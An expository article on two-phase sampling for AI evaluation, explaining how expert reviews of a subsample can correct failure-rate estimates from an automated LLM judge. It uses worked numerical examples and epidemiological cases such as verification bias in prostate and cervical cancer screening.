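# Two-phase sampling for deciding which AI outputs get expert review

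## Cheap measurements on everything, expert judgment on some

Two-phase sampling is a statistical design for studies with two ways of measuring something, one cheap and rough, the other expensive and accurate. Researchers take the cheap measurement on every unit and the expensive one on a chosen subset, then combine the two to estimate what the expensive measurement would have shown on every unit. Survey statisticians worked out the theory in the 1930s, and epidemiologists took it up in the 1980s. It is now useful for testing AI models, where software can grade every output but qualified people have time to read only some.

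The standard medical example is Wilms tumour, a rare kidney cancer of childhood. A child's prognosis depends partly on the tumour's histology, meaning how its cells look under a microscope, and classifying them is difficult. A pathologist at the child's own hospital makes one reading. An expert at a central laboratory makes another, which predicts relapse much better. Lumley (2024), in *Two-phase designs in epidemiology*, works through the case where every child has a local reading and only a sample has a central one. (The central laboratory in fact read the slides of every child in the study, so statisticians can compare a two-phase estimate with the full answer.)

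Evaluators of language models face much the same problem. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often a chatbot gives patients unsafe advice. An automated judge, usually another language model with grading instructions, can score every answer cheaply. Doctors would grade the answers better, but they cannot read them all. The judge corresponds to the local pathologist and the doctor to the central one.

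### Terms and notation

In phase one, the evaluator takes a cheap measurement on all N units. In phase two, the evaluator also takes an expensive measurement on a subsample of n units. In model evaluation, a unit is usually a single output, such as an answer or a summary. The cheap measurement on output i is its judge score, Ŷᵢ, and the expensive one is its expert verdict, Yᵢ, a rating by a qualified person. Either can be a grade on a scale, but in the simplest case it is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable output.

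The expert verdict defines the quantity to estimate. Call it θ, the average verdict that experts would give if they read everything:

θ = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

With yes-or-no verdicts, θ is the failure rate. This definition assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct, although doctors disagree with each other and make mistakes.

The inclusion probability πᵢ is the chance that output i enters phase two, and the evaluator sets it. In a simple random sample, every output has the same chance, π = n/N. In a stratified sample, the evaluator uses phase-one information to sort the outputs into groups, called strata, and samples each at its own rate. Graziano, Valsecchi and Rebora (2021), in *Sampling strategies to evaluate the prognostic value of a new biomarker*, note that the rate is usually higher in the more informative strata. So πᵢ can depend on the judge score, or on anything else the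 evaluator knows before the experts start reading. But it must be above zero for every output, because if some kind of output can never reach an expert, the verdicts contain no information about it. Saegusa and Wellner (2013) build this condition into their theory in *Weighted Likelihood Estimation Under Two-Phase Sampling*.

Bias, standard error and mean squared error describe how good an estimate is. All three are defined by what would happen if the evaluator drew phase two over and over from the same N outputs and computed an estimate each time. Bias is the average of those estimates minus θ. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and the standard error is its square root, which is in the same units as the estimate. Graziano and colleagues measured bias and standard error in almost exactly this way, by simulating 2,000 cohorts and sampling from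 each. More expert reviews reduce the standard error, but not a bias that comes from the method itself. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and it gives a single figure for comparing a biased method with a noisy one.

### Where the design comes from

The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the theory in 1938 under the name double sampling. Kono (1950), in *Note on the double sampling method*, restates the problem compactly. An investigator wants the average of some characteristic that is costly to record, and a second characteristic, correlated with it, is cheap. The investigator draws a large random sample, records the cheap characteristic and uses it to form strata. A smaller sample from each stratum then supplies the costly measurements. If one costly measurement costs A and one cheap measurement costs B, a total budget of C imposes the constraint

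An + BN = C

so that every extra cheap measurement takes money away from the costly ones. Neyman found the split that makes the estimate most precise. Kono, assuming normally distributed measurements, asked when the whole exercise beats spending the budget on a simple random sample, and showed that it has no advantage if the two characteristics are uncorrelated. With an automated judge B is close to zero, so much of Neyman's trade-off disappears. The evaluator scores everything, and the harder decision is where to spend the n expert reviews.

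The vocabulary has shifted since then. Survey statisticians use the term "two-phase sampling" when the second sample is a subset of the first. According to the Statistics Canada article *Double sampling*, this is usually assumed but not necessary. Many epidemiologists write "two-stage" for the same thing.

In 1982 White proposed a two-stage study for epidemiologists investigating the link between a rare exposure and a rare disease. An ordinary case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who do not, and if the exposure is rare, hardly anyone in either group will have had it. But investigators who already know everyone's disease and exposure status can choose whom to question further, and can include a large share of the exposed. White's analysis dealt with a single yes-or-no exposure. Cain and Breslow (1988) developed logistic regression for two-stage studies. They point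 out that an investigator who samples on disease alone and then ignores the first stage still gets unbiased estimates of the exposure's effect, though the estimates may be highly inefficient.

A planning example in *Flexible Two-Phase studies for rare exposures* (Wild, Andrieu and colleagues, 2008) illustrates how inefficient it can be to choose people without using the cheap measurement. The example concerns bladder cancer and exposure to metalworking fluids, which about 7% of people without the disease have had. The cheap measurement is one question: have you ever worked in the metal industry? Wild and colleagues planned full interviews with 305 people, 245 of whom would have answered yes. They calculated a standard error of 0.247 for the log odds ratio, a measure of how strongly exposure and disease go together. Interviewing the same numbers of people with and without the disease, but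 ignoring the question, would give a standard error of 0.400. Reducing that to 0.247 would take about 2.6 times as many interviews.

Prentice (1986), in *A case-cohort design for epidemiologic cohort studies and disease prevention trials*, introduced a design in which researchers take detailed measurements only on the people who fall ill and on a random subcohort. Graziano and colleagues treat this design and the case-control study as two-phase designs, with the whole cohort as phase one.

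### Replacing experts or adding to them

Evaluators of language models commonly use expert ratings only to decide whether an LLM judge can replace the experts. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the routine. The evaluators collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, that is, on whichever outputs are easiest to get rated, and compute how well the judge agrees with the experts. If agreement clears some threshold, they discard the expert ratings and report only the judge's.

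Kim accepts that this may be adequate for low-stakes benchmarking but objects to it for clinical monitoring and safety audits. High agreement does not show that the judge and the expert are rating the same thing. Agreement also varies with the kind of question, and a single overall figure would hide that variation. Kim cites work by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.) Evaluators also seldom justify the size of the validation sample.

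The outputs in the convenience sample also have no known inclusion probabilities, so even a careful measurement of the judge's errors on them does not guarantee similar errors on the other outputs, which may be longer, harder or on different subjects.

Kim's alternative reverses the roles of the two kinds of rating, so that the expert ratings are the quantity of interest and the judge's ratings are auxiliary data. The judge first rates every output, then experts rate a subsample, and the analyst treats the expert verdicts on the remaining outputs as missing data. Analysts usually have to guess why data are missing, but here the evaluator decided which outputs the experts would skip and so knows exactly each output's probability of being selected for expert review. Kim borrows an estimator from the missing-data literature of the 1990s that predicts the missing verdicts from the judge's ratings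 and then corrects the predictions using the verdicts the experts gave. Because the selection probabilities are known, the estimate remains valid even when the judge predicts badly. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise, and Kim uses this relationship to derive a formula for the number of expert reviews a study needs.

In active learning, a developer also chooses items for people to label, but uses the labels to train a model to do better on future items, whereas Kim's design uses them as the measurement.

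The same structure appears wherever researchers use a model's output as data. Kluger and Bates (2026), in *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the example of protein structures, which a language model can predict much faster than crystallography can measure them. They write that treating the predictions as measurements biases estimates and makes confidence intervals invalid. They correct for this, again, with a small set of true measurements, and they connect two-phase sampling with prediction-powered inference, the machine-learning name for a family of such corrections.

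### A running example

Suppose a model has produced 10,000 outputs and an automated judge has flagged 500 of them as failures. Experts have time to read 500 outputs. The table gives the verdicts they would reach if they read all 10,000.

| | Failure (expert verdict) | Acceptable (expert verdict) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
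| Total | 395 | 9,605 | 10,000 |

The true failure rate θ is 395 in 10,000, or 3.95%. A real evaluator would start out knowing only the right-hand column and would have to learn about the rest from the 500 expert reviews.

This judge is fairly good. It catches 300 of the 395 failures (76% sensitivity) and passes 9,405 of the 9,605 acceptable outputs (97.9% specificity). *Bootstrapping Two-phase Sampling* (2014) reports similar figures for the hospital pathologists in the Wilms tumour data, whose readings had 74% sensitivity and 98% specificity when compared with the central laboratory's.

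An evaluator who trusts the judge alone would report a failure rate of 5.00%, which is 1.05 percentage points too high and more than a quarter above the true rate. Scoring more outputs of the same kind would not correct this error, and an agreement check would probably not catch it. On the full set, the judge and experts agree on 97.05% of outputs, with a kappa of about 0.66. That agreement rate is only one percentage point higher than the 96.05% that a judge would get by never flagging anything.

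The bias also can't be judged from the agreement rate. It depends on the number of false alarms minus the number of misses, 200 − 95 = 105 outputs or 1.05% of the total, whereas agreement depends on their sum, 295. A judge with 295 misses and no false alarms would have the same 97.05% agreement but would give a failure rate of 1.00%.

An evaluator who ignores the judge and relies on experts alone would draw 500 outputs at random, each with inclusion probability π = 500/10,000 = 0.05, and report the share that fail. This estimate has no bias. Its standard error is

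SE = √[(1 − n/N) × θ(1 − θ)/n] = √[0.95 × 0.0395 × 0.9605/500] ≈ 0.0085

or about 0.85 percentage points. The factor 1 − n/N is the finite-population correction. It is there because the experts never read the same output twice, so the 500 they have read leave only 9,500 to be uncertain about. Without the correction the standard error is 0.87 points, and that is the better figure if the 10,000 outputs are themselves a random sample of a model's behaviour and the evaluator cares about the behaviour in general. The difference is small in this example, but it grows with the fraction that experts read. Saegusa and Wellner find the same pattern in far more complicated models: sampling without replacement gives smaller variances than the independent coin-flips that most of the theory assumes, so intervals based on coin-flips are often wider than necessary.

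A standard error of 0.85 points is large next to a rate of 3.95%. Even if the sample estimate were exactly right, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.3% to 5.6%, which includes the judge's incorrect estimate of 5.00%. But about 333 random expert reviews are enough to bring the standard error down to 1.05 points, the size of the judge's bias. With all 500 reviews, the experts' estimate has a somewhat lower mean squared error than the judge's.

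Experts spend most of that effort on outputs that will almost certainly pass. On average, a random sample of 500 contains 25 flagged outputs and 475 unflagged ones, and fewer than five of the 475 are failures. The estimate also doesn't use the 10,000 judge scores. Halving the standard error with simple random sampling would require about 1,740 expert reviews instead of 500.

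## Bias from choosing what experts see, and weighting to remove it

An evaluator may prefer to send experts only the outputs that the judge has flagged, so that they don't use their time on outputs that pass. In the running example, the flagged outputs would take up all 500 reviews. The experts would find 300 failures, against about 20 in a random sample of the same size, but they would see none of the 95 failures that the judge missed. The judge's sensitivity would therefore appear to be 300 out of 300, or 100%, when it is really 76%. Its specificity would appear to be zero, because every acceptable output the experts reviewed would be a false alarm.

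Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It arises when the result of a cheap test determines who gets an expensive one and the analysis ignores that selection. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives prostate cancer screening as a typical case. The cheap test measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood, and the expensive one is a biopsy. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so researchers learn little about how many men below the threshold have cancer.

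The resulting error can be large. *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013) describes an analysis by Punglia and colleagues of men under 60. Among the men who had biopsies, a PSA cut-off of 4.1 seemed to detect about 43% of cancers, with a false-positive rate of 22%. Correcting for who had a biopsy lowered these figures to 18% and 2%.

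A prevention trial later gave a more direct check, because its doctors recommended a biopsy to every man still free of cancer after seven years. In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues found a sensitivity of 20.5% and a specificity of 93.8% at the same cut-off. The comparison is rough, since the trial admitted only men of 55 or over whose PSA was low at the start, and about a third of those analysed never had a biopsy. Still, this sensitivity is much closer to the corrected figure than to the uncorrected one.

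Including some unflagged outputs does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the evaluator randomly picks 250 flagged and 250 unflagged outputs. On average, the experts find 150 failures among the flagged outputs and 2.5 among the unflagged. Pooling the two samples gives a failure rate of 152.5/500, or 30.5%, nearly eight times the true rate. Doubling both samples would still give 30.5% on average.

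The size of this error has a simple formula. If the evaluator pools the verdicts, the failure rate is off by approximately

Cov(π, Y) / π̄

where Cov(π, Y) is the covariance, over all N outputs, between the inclusion probability and the expert verdict, and π̄ is the average inclusion probability. In the example this is 0.0133/0.05, or about 27 percentage points. The error vanishes if every output has the same chance of review, or if failures are equally common in the two groups.

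Bradley and colleagues say that either of these is enough to prevent verification bias in general, but that is wrong for sensitivity, which unequal review rates bias by themselves. If experts read 90% of flagged outputs and 10% of unflagged ones, they see 90% of the failures the judge caught and 10% of those it missed, however common failures are in each group.

### Weighting each verdict by the outputs it stands for

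The evaluator can undo the bias because the evaluator created it, and knows by how much each group is over-represented. Experts read 250 of the 500 flagged outputs, so each one they read stands for 2. They read 250 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs, so each of those stands for 38. These numbers are the design weights, one divided by the inclusion probability. Counting each failure by its weight gives, on average,

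2 × 150 + 38 × 2.5 = 300 + 95 = 395

which is the true number of failures.

Horvitz and Thompson published the general form of this estimator in 1952. Let Rᵢ be 1 if output i enters phase two and 0 if it does not. The estimate of the failure rate is

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ RᵢYᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over all N outputs. Outputs that no expert has read contribute zero, so the evaluator doesn't need their verdicts to compute it.

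The proof that the estimate has no bias takes one line. The verdicts Yᵢ are fixed numbers, whether or not anyone has looked at them, and the only random element is the draw. By definition the average value of Rᵢ over repeated draws is πᵢ. So

E[θ̂] = (1/N) × Σ E[Rᵢ]Yᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) × Σ πᵢYᵢ/πᵢ = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ = θ

The proof holds even when outputs don't enter the sample independently of each other, as in the 250/250 design, where no more flagged outputs can enter once the sample has 250. It also doesn't depend on the judge's accuracy, so even a judge that flagged outputs at random would not bias the estimate.

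For the standard error, write Nₕ for the number of outputs in stratum h, nₕ for the number that experts read and Sₕ² for the variance of the verdicts in that stratum. With yes-or-no verdicts, Sₕ² is very nearly pₕ(1 − pₕ), where pₕ is the stratum's failure rate. Then

Var(θ̂) = (1/N²) × Σ Nₕ² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × Sₕ²/nₕ

where the sum now runs over the strata. The flagged stratum contributes about 120 to the sum and the unflagged stratum about 3,480. The total is 3,600, whose square root is 60 outputs, so the standard error is 0.60 percentage points. A simple random sample of 500 had a standard error of 0.85 points, and it would take about 950 random reviews to do as well as these 500.

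About 97% of the variance comes from the unflagged outputs, because the experts find only two or three failures there and each one adds 38 to the estimated count. Splitting the reviews evenly between flagged and unflagged outputs is therefore not the best choice.

### Getting the judge's error rates from the same reviews

The 500 verdicts can also correct the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Begg and Greenes published the standard method for diagnostic tests in 1983. It starts from quantities that selection on the test result leaves alone. Among the flagged outputs, the experts' sample is random, so the 60% failure rate that they find there is an unbiased estimate for all flagged outputs. The same goes for the 1% that they find among the unflagged ones. And the evaluator knows without any sampling that the judge flagged 5% of outputs. Bayes' theorem turns these into

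sensitivity = (0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.0300/0.0395 ≈ 75.9%

specificity = (0.95 × 0.99) / (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.40) = 0.9405/0.9605 ≈ 97.9%

The table compares what each analysis gives when the samples contain exactly the expected number of failures.

| | Flagged outputs only | 250 + 250, pooled | 250 + 250, weighted | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 60.0% | 30.5% | 3.95% | 3.95% |
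| Judge's sensitivity | 100% | 98.4% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Judge's specificity | 0% | 71.2% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Share of flagged outputs that fail | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

Uncorrected figures can make a test look sensitive but not specific when the opposite is true. Cronin and Vickers give a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Using only the patients with biopsies, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. The correction divides each count by the fraction of patients with that scan result who had a biopsy, which is three-quarters for abnormal scans and a tenth for normal ones. The 50 cancers become 67 and the 5 become 50. The corrected sensitivity is 57% and the corrected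 specificity is 91%.

An evaluator can get the same answer by weighting. *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2022) gives the estimated sensitivity as the total weight of the failures the test caught divided by the total weight of all the failures found. In the running example this is (2 × 150)/(2 × 150 + 38 × 2.5), or 75.9%. The two methods must agree when the strata are the test results, because multiplying 150 failures by 500/250 is the same as applying a failure rate of 150/250 to 500 outputs. In simulations for *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) compared the methods under 24 combinations of prevalence, accuracy and sample size, and the average estimates matched to three decimal places every time.

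### What the proof needs

The proof divides by πᵢ, so no inclusion probability can be zero. An evaluator who sent experts only the flagged outputs, each with weight 1, would estimate a failure rate of 300/10,000, or 3.00%. That is the correct rate for failures the judge caught, but it omits the 95 others, which had no chance of being reviewed. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, make the same point about screening, where the Begg-Greenes correction is impossible if nobody with a negative result has the definitive test. They recommend giving that test to a random sample of people with negative results.

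The πᵢ in the formula must also be the probabilities with which outputs were actually selected, and ordinary data handling can change these. For example, a script might draw 250 of the 9,500 unflagged outputs and then replace any that are too long for the reviewing software. The long outputs then have an inclusion probability of zero, and the others have a slightly higher probability than the evaluator recorded.

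The safest way to know the selection probabilities is to let selection depend only on recorded phase-one data and a random number generator. Statisticians then describe the unread verdicts as missing at random, meaning that among outputs with the same recorded data, those that experts read and those that they skip differ only by luck. Outputs with different recorded data can still have different chances of review. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, use the same framework to test classifiers when people have labelled only some of the items. Their basic estimator requires the stronger assumption that labelling is unrelated to the items, and they develop other versions for when the labelled items differ systematically from the rest.

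A reviewer who picks interesting cases by hand breaks this condition. Suppose the reviewer browses the unflagged outputs and chooses 250 that look worth reading, and a failure is four times as likely to be chosen as an acceptable output. The experts will find about 9.7 failures among the 250 instead of 2.5. If the evaluator still gives each output a weight of 38, the estimated number of failures is 300 + 369 = 669, a failure rate of 6.7%, which is further from the true rate than the judge's 5.00%.

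The correct weights would be smaller for the failures than for the acceptable outputs, but nobody can calculate them because they depend on how well the reviewer spots likely failures. Nobody can detect the bias from the data either, since ten failures in 250 could just as well come from random sampling of a group with a 4% failure rate. A reviewer who avoids long or tedious outputs could bias the estimate downward in the same way.

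Doctors often use their own judgment to choose which patients get the definitive check. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the estimated share of positives who have the disease is unbiased if only the test result decides who gets checked, but this no longer holds if other information about the patient also influences the decision. One remedy is to record that information and use it in the correction. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does this for breast cancer by adding imaging and clinical findings to the Begg-Greenes formula. The correction assumes that the disease affects who gets checked only through the test result and the recorded findings.

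Hand-picking also does not bias the estimate if the evaluator puts the picks in a stratum of their own. Suppose a reviewer lists 50 suspicious unflagged outputs before the draw. The experts read all 50, each with an inclusion probability of 1 and a weight of 1. They then read 200 drawn at random from the remaining 9,450, each with a weight of 47.25. The picks improve the estimate if the reviewer chose well and do little harm otherwise.

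### Dividing by the sum of the weights

In the 250/250 design, the weights always add up to 250 × 2 + 250 × 38 = 10,000, which is N. In other designs, the sum can differ from N. For example, if an evaluator selects each output independently, with probability 1/2 if it is flagged and 1/38 if it is not, the number of reviews and the sum of the weights both vary from draw to draw. When the weights sum to more than N, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate of a high rate can exceed 100%.

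The usual repair is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

θ̂ = Σ RᵢwᵢYᵢ / Σ Rᵢwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1/πᵢ

Statisticians often call this the Hájek estimator. It is a ratio of two random quantities, so it has a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. Under coin-flip sampling, it barely changes the standard error of the failure rate, which is about 0.64 points, compared with 0.62 for the original version.

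The choice of divisor greatly affects the standard error of the estimated share of acceptable outputs. Dividing by N gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, because almost every output that experts read adds its weight to the total, so the total varies with how many outputs happen to be selected. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 0.64 points, the same as for the failure rate, because the two estimated rates then always add up to 100%. The weighted formula for sensitivity also divides by a sum of weights, in this case the weights of the failures. If the evaluator can fix the sample size in each stratum, both divisors give the same overall rates.

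### Estimating the standard error, and what large weights do to it

The figure of 0.60 points used the true failure rates in each stratum. A real evaluator has only the sample, and replaces Sₕ² with the variance of the verdicts that the experts gave in that stratum:

sₕ² = nₕ/(nₕ − 1) × p̂ₕ(1 − p̂ₕ)

Here p̂ₕ is the failure rate the experts found. With 150 flagged failures and 3 unflagged ones, the estimated rate is 4.14% and its standard error is 0.66 points. With 2 unflagged failures instead of 3, the estimate falls to 3.76% and the standard error to 0.54 points. So a sample that happens to miss failures gives an estimate that is too low and looks more precise than it is.

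Alternatively, the evaluator can use the bootstrap, which means drawing many new samples from the reviewed outputs, with replacement and within each stratum, recomputing the estimate for each sample and measuring how much the estimates vary. With few reviews, the choice of method can matter. Arifin and Yusof reanalysed data on diaphanography, an old technique used to look for breast cancer by shining light through the breast. Of 900 patients, only 88 had a biopsy. The test's sensitivity was 79% among those 88 and 29% after correction. The Begg-Greenes formula gave a 95% confidence interval of 13% to 45%, while bootstrapping the weighted estimate gave 18% to 55%.

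Large weights make all of this worse. If experts select outputs by independent coin flips, the variance of the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is

Var(θ̂) = (1/N²) × Σ Yᵢ² × (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

and a failure with an inclusion probability of 1 in 1,000 contributes 999 to the sum, while one with a probability of 1/2 contributes 1.

Suppose the experts read 490 flagged outputs and only 10 unflagged ones, so that each unflagged output they read has a weight of 950. The estimate is still unbiased, but its standard error is now 3.0 points, five times as large as before. About nine times in ten, the 10 unflagged outputs include no failure and the estimate is close to 3.0%. The rest of the time they usually include one, and the estimate jumps to about 12.5%. Over many samples the estimates average 3.95%, the true rate, but the evaluator draws only one sample. When it contains no unflagged failure, the estimated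 variance in that stratum is zero, so the evaluator would report roughly 3.0%, give or take 0.03 points. That interval is far too narrow and excludes the true rate. Samples with few or no unflagged failures need other methods.

IP1-PROSTAGRAM, a study that screened men for prostate cancer with PSA, magnetic resonance imaging and ultrasound, came close to this. Of the 403 men that Day and colleagues analysed, 221 were negative on all three tests, and only one of these had a biopsy, which found no significant cancer. The Begg-Greenes correction therefore treats all 221 as free of significant cancer and estimates a total of 18 cases. If that one biopsy had found significant cancer, the estimate would have been about 240. The man had the biopsy because software for reading scans had detected a lesion, so he was not a random choice either.

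Unequal weights also have a cost when the strata are irrelevant to the question. Suppose that the evaluator uses the 250/250 sample to estimate how many outputs contain a spelling mistake, and that 20% do, whether or not the judge flagged them. The standard error is 2.4 points, against 1.7 for a simple random sample of the same size. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

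taken over the reviewed outputs. Here it is 10,000²/362,000, or about 276, so for this question the 500 reviews are worth about 276 random ones. The measure is a poor guide to the failure rate, for which the same sample is worth about 950, because it ignores what the judge scores reveal about failures.

Some analysts cap very large weights, which lowers the variance but brings back some bias. If the evaluator capped the weight of 38 at 20, the average estimate would be 3.5% instead of 3.95%, and the standard error would fall from 0.60 to 0.33 points. The mean squared error would be slightly lower. But the evaluator could not know the size of the bias, and confidence intervals would be narrower and centred in the wrong place. Weight calibration, which adjusts the weights to match known phase-one totals, can often reduce the variance without this drawback.

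### Correcting a cervical screening study

Gravitt, Paul and colleagues (2010), in *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, built a correction for this bias into a study of cervical screening in Andhra Pradesh, India. They gave 2,331 women three cheap tests: a Pap smear, a DNA test for human papillomavirus (HPV), and visual inspection after applying acetic acid (VIA). The expensive check was colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix, with a biopsy of anything suspicious. They planned to give it to every woman with at least one positive test and to a random 20% of all the women, whatever their results. If everyone had complied, each woman with a positive test would have had a weight of 1, and each woman who had colposcopy without a positive test would have had a weight of about 5.

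Of the 582 women whom the researchers called back after a positive test, 256 never came, and over a hundred women who had a colposcopy refused the biopsy that it called for. In the end, 675 women had a complete diagnosis. Gravitt and colleagues sorted the women into eight strata, one for each combination of the three results. Within each stratum, they weighted the women with a diagnosis to represent everyone who had come for colposcopy, then weighted the colposcopy group to represent all 2,331 women. The table gives the results for moderate or severe precancerous lesions and cancer together.

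| Test | Sensitivity, uncorrected | Sensitivity, weighted | Specificity, uncorrected | Specificity, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPV DNA | 84.2% | 61.2% | 81.3% | 90.9% |
| Pap smear | 63.2% | 46.5% | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| VIA | 26.3% | 16.7% | 76.4% | 87.4% |

The correction didn't change the ranking of the tests, but it lowered the sensitivity of the best one, the HPV test, by 23 percentage points. This drop is based on very little evidence. The study found only 19 cases, and the HPV test missed three of them. After weighting, those three account for 39% of the estimated disease. In the whole study, 1,598 women were negative on all three tests, and 304 of them were randomly assigned to colposcopy. One case was found among those 304, and weighting counted it as at least five.

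The weights also depend partly on an assumption, because the researchers set the 20% but the women decided whether to come back and whether to accept a biopsy. Gravitt and colleagues say the correction assumes that women who refused had the same disease rate as women in the same stratum who accepted. An evaluator whose experts skip some of the outputs they receive would have to make a similar assumption.

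Gravitt and colleagues also doubted some of the diagnoses. Two of the three cases that the HPV test missed were negative for 37 types of the virus on a more detailed test, which suggested that these lesions were unrelated to HPV and that the pathologist had misclassified them. Weighting magnifies such mistakes along with the correct diagnoses. When they left out the moderate lesions, which are the hardest to diagnose reliably, the HPV test's weighted sensitivity was 100%.

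## Correcting cheap scores with expert verdicts

The judge's scores help decide which outputs the experts read, but a weighted estimate then ignores the scores of the outputs they don't read. If experts read a simple random sample of 500 outputs in the running example, the other 9,500 scores go unused. Statisticians have several ways of using them. The formulas look different, but for an average the methods are closely related or even identical.

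### The difference estimator

The simplest approach starts from the judge's average over all outputs and adds the average amount by which the experts disagreed with it:

θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ Ŷᵢ + (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ)

This is the difference estimator, and both sums run over all N outputs. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, traces it to a 1976 paper by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman. (The Rogan-Gladen correction, which works back from the judge's sensitivity and specificity, is a different method.)

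Suppose the random sample of 500 contains 30 flagged outputs, five more than expected. The experts find 18 failures among those 30 and 5 among the other 470. The verdicts alone give a failure rate of 23/500, or 4.6%. The judge flagged 6.0% of the same outputs, so its rate on this sample is 1.4 percentage points too high. Subtracting 1.4 points from its overall rate of 5.0% gives an estimate of 3.6%.

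The estimator has no bias in simple random sampling, and the proof needs nothing from the judge. The first sum is a known number that doesn't vary from draw to draw. In the second, the average difference among reviewed outputs is an unbiased estimate of the average difference among all outputs. So over repeated draws the estimate averages

(average Ŷ) + (average Y − average Ŷ) = average Y = θ

and the judge's scores cancel, whatever they are.

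The judge's quality does affect the variance. Write eᵢ = Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ for the difference, or residual, on output i, and Sₑ² for the variance of the residuals over all N outputs. Only the second sum depends on the draw, so

Var(θ̂) = (1 − n/N) × Sₑ²/n

This is the formula for a simple random sample, with residuals in place of verdicts. In the running example, the residual is −1 for the 200 false alarms, +1 for the 95 misses and 0 for the other 9,705 outputs. Its variance is 0.0295 − 0.0105² ≈ 0.0294, compared with 0.0379 for the verdicts. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.0294/500) ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points, down from 0.85 with verdicts alone.

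The variance depends on how much the residuals vary, not on their average size. If a judge scored every output exactly 10 points too high on a 100-point scale, one expert review would be enough to correct the error.

The proof assumes that the same judge scored every output and that its scores were fixed before the sample for expert review was drawn. Mozer points out that providers often update language models without notice. If one version scores the reviewed outputs and a later version scores the rest, the errors that experts find in the first version's scores are weak evidence about the errors in the later version's.

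The correction can't repair a badly chosen sample either. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, using 46,418 records of housing prices with both the true prices and predictions from satellite images. They made expensive housing 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the labelled sample. Every method they tried gave biased regression coefficients, including the one that ignored the predictions, and the bias generally grew with the amount of oversampling.

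### Tuning the correction

In the sample with 30 flagged outputs, the difference estimator overcorrected because it counted each of the five surplus flags as one extra failure. Each surplus flag added only about 0.59 failures on average, since 60% of flagged outputs fail, compared with 1% of the unflagged outputs they replaced.

The evaluator can allow for this with a coefficient, λ:

θ̂ = (expert average, reviewed) + λ × (judge average, all − judge average, reviewed)

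With λ = 0, this is the experts' average alone. With λ = 1, it is the difference estimator with its terms rearranged. The bracket averages zero over repeated draws, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance. Its variance is

Var(θ̂) = (1 − n/N)/n × [Var(Y) − 2λ × Cov(Y, Ŷ) + λ² × Var(Ŷ)]

which is smallest when

λ = Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ)

This is the slope of a straight-line regression of verdicts on scores, and survey statisticians call the result the regression estimator. When the score is just flagged or unflagged, the slope equals the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the rate among unflagged ones, here 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59. With this slope, the bracket shrinks to Var(Y) × (1 − R²). In the running example, R² is about 0.44, so the standard error is 0.85 × √0.56, or 0.64 percentage points. Without the judge, experts would need to read about 850 random outputs to get the same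 standard error.

For the sample with 30 flagged outputs, the methods give these results:

| Method | Estimated failure rate | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | 4.60% | 0.91 points |
| Difference estimator | 3.60% | 0.80 points |
| Regression estimator, λ = 0.59 | 4.01% | 0.68 points |

The true rate is 3.95%. In another sample the difference estimator might come closest, but over many samples the regression estimator has the smallest error.

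Tuning matters more when the judge is poor. The next table uses the same 395 failures and 500 random reviews with different judges. An estimate from the expert verdicts alone would have a standard error of 0.85 points in every row.

| Judge | Best λ | Difference estimator | Regression estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.59 | 0.75 points | 0.64 points |
| 400 false alarms instead of 200 | 0.42 | 0.96 points | 0.71 points |
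| Flags 5% of outputs at random | 0 | 1.27 points | 0.85 points |
| Running example, every score reversed | −0.59 | 1.64 points | 0.64 points |

None of these judges biases the difference estimator, but three of them make it noisier than using the expert labels alone. Song and colleagues show that when experts label only a small fraction of the data, the difference estimator is less noisy than the labels alone only if Var(Ŷ) is less than twice Cov(Y, Ŷ), or equivalently, if the best λ is above one half. The judge in the running example narrowly meets this condition.

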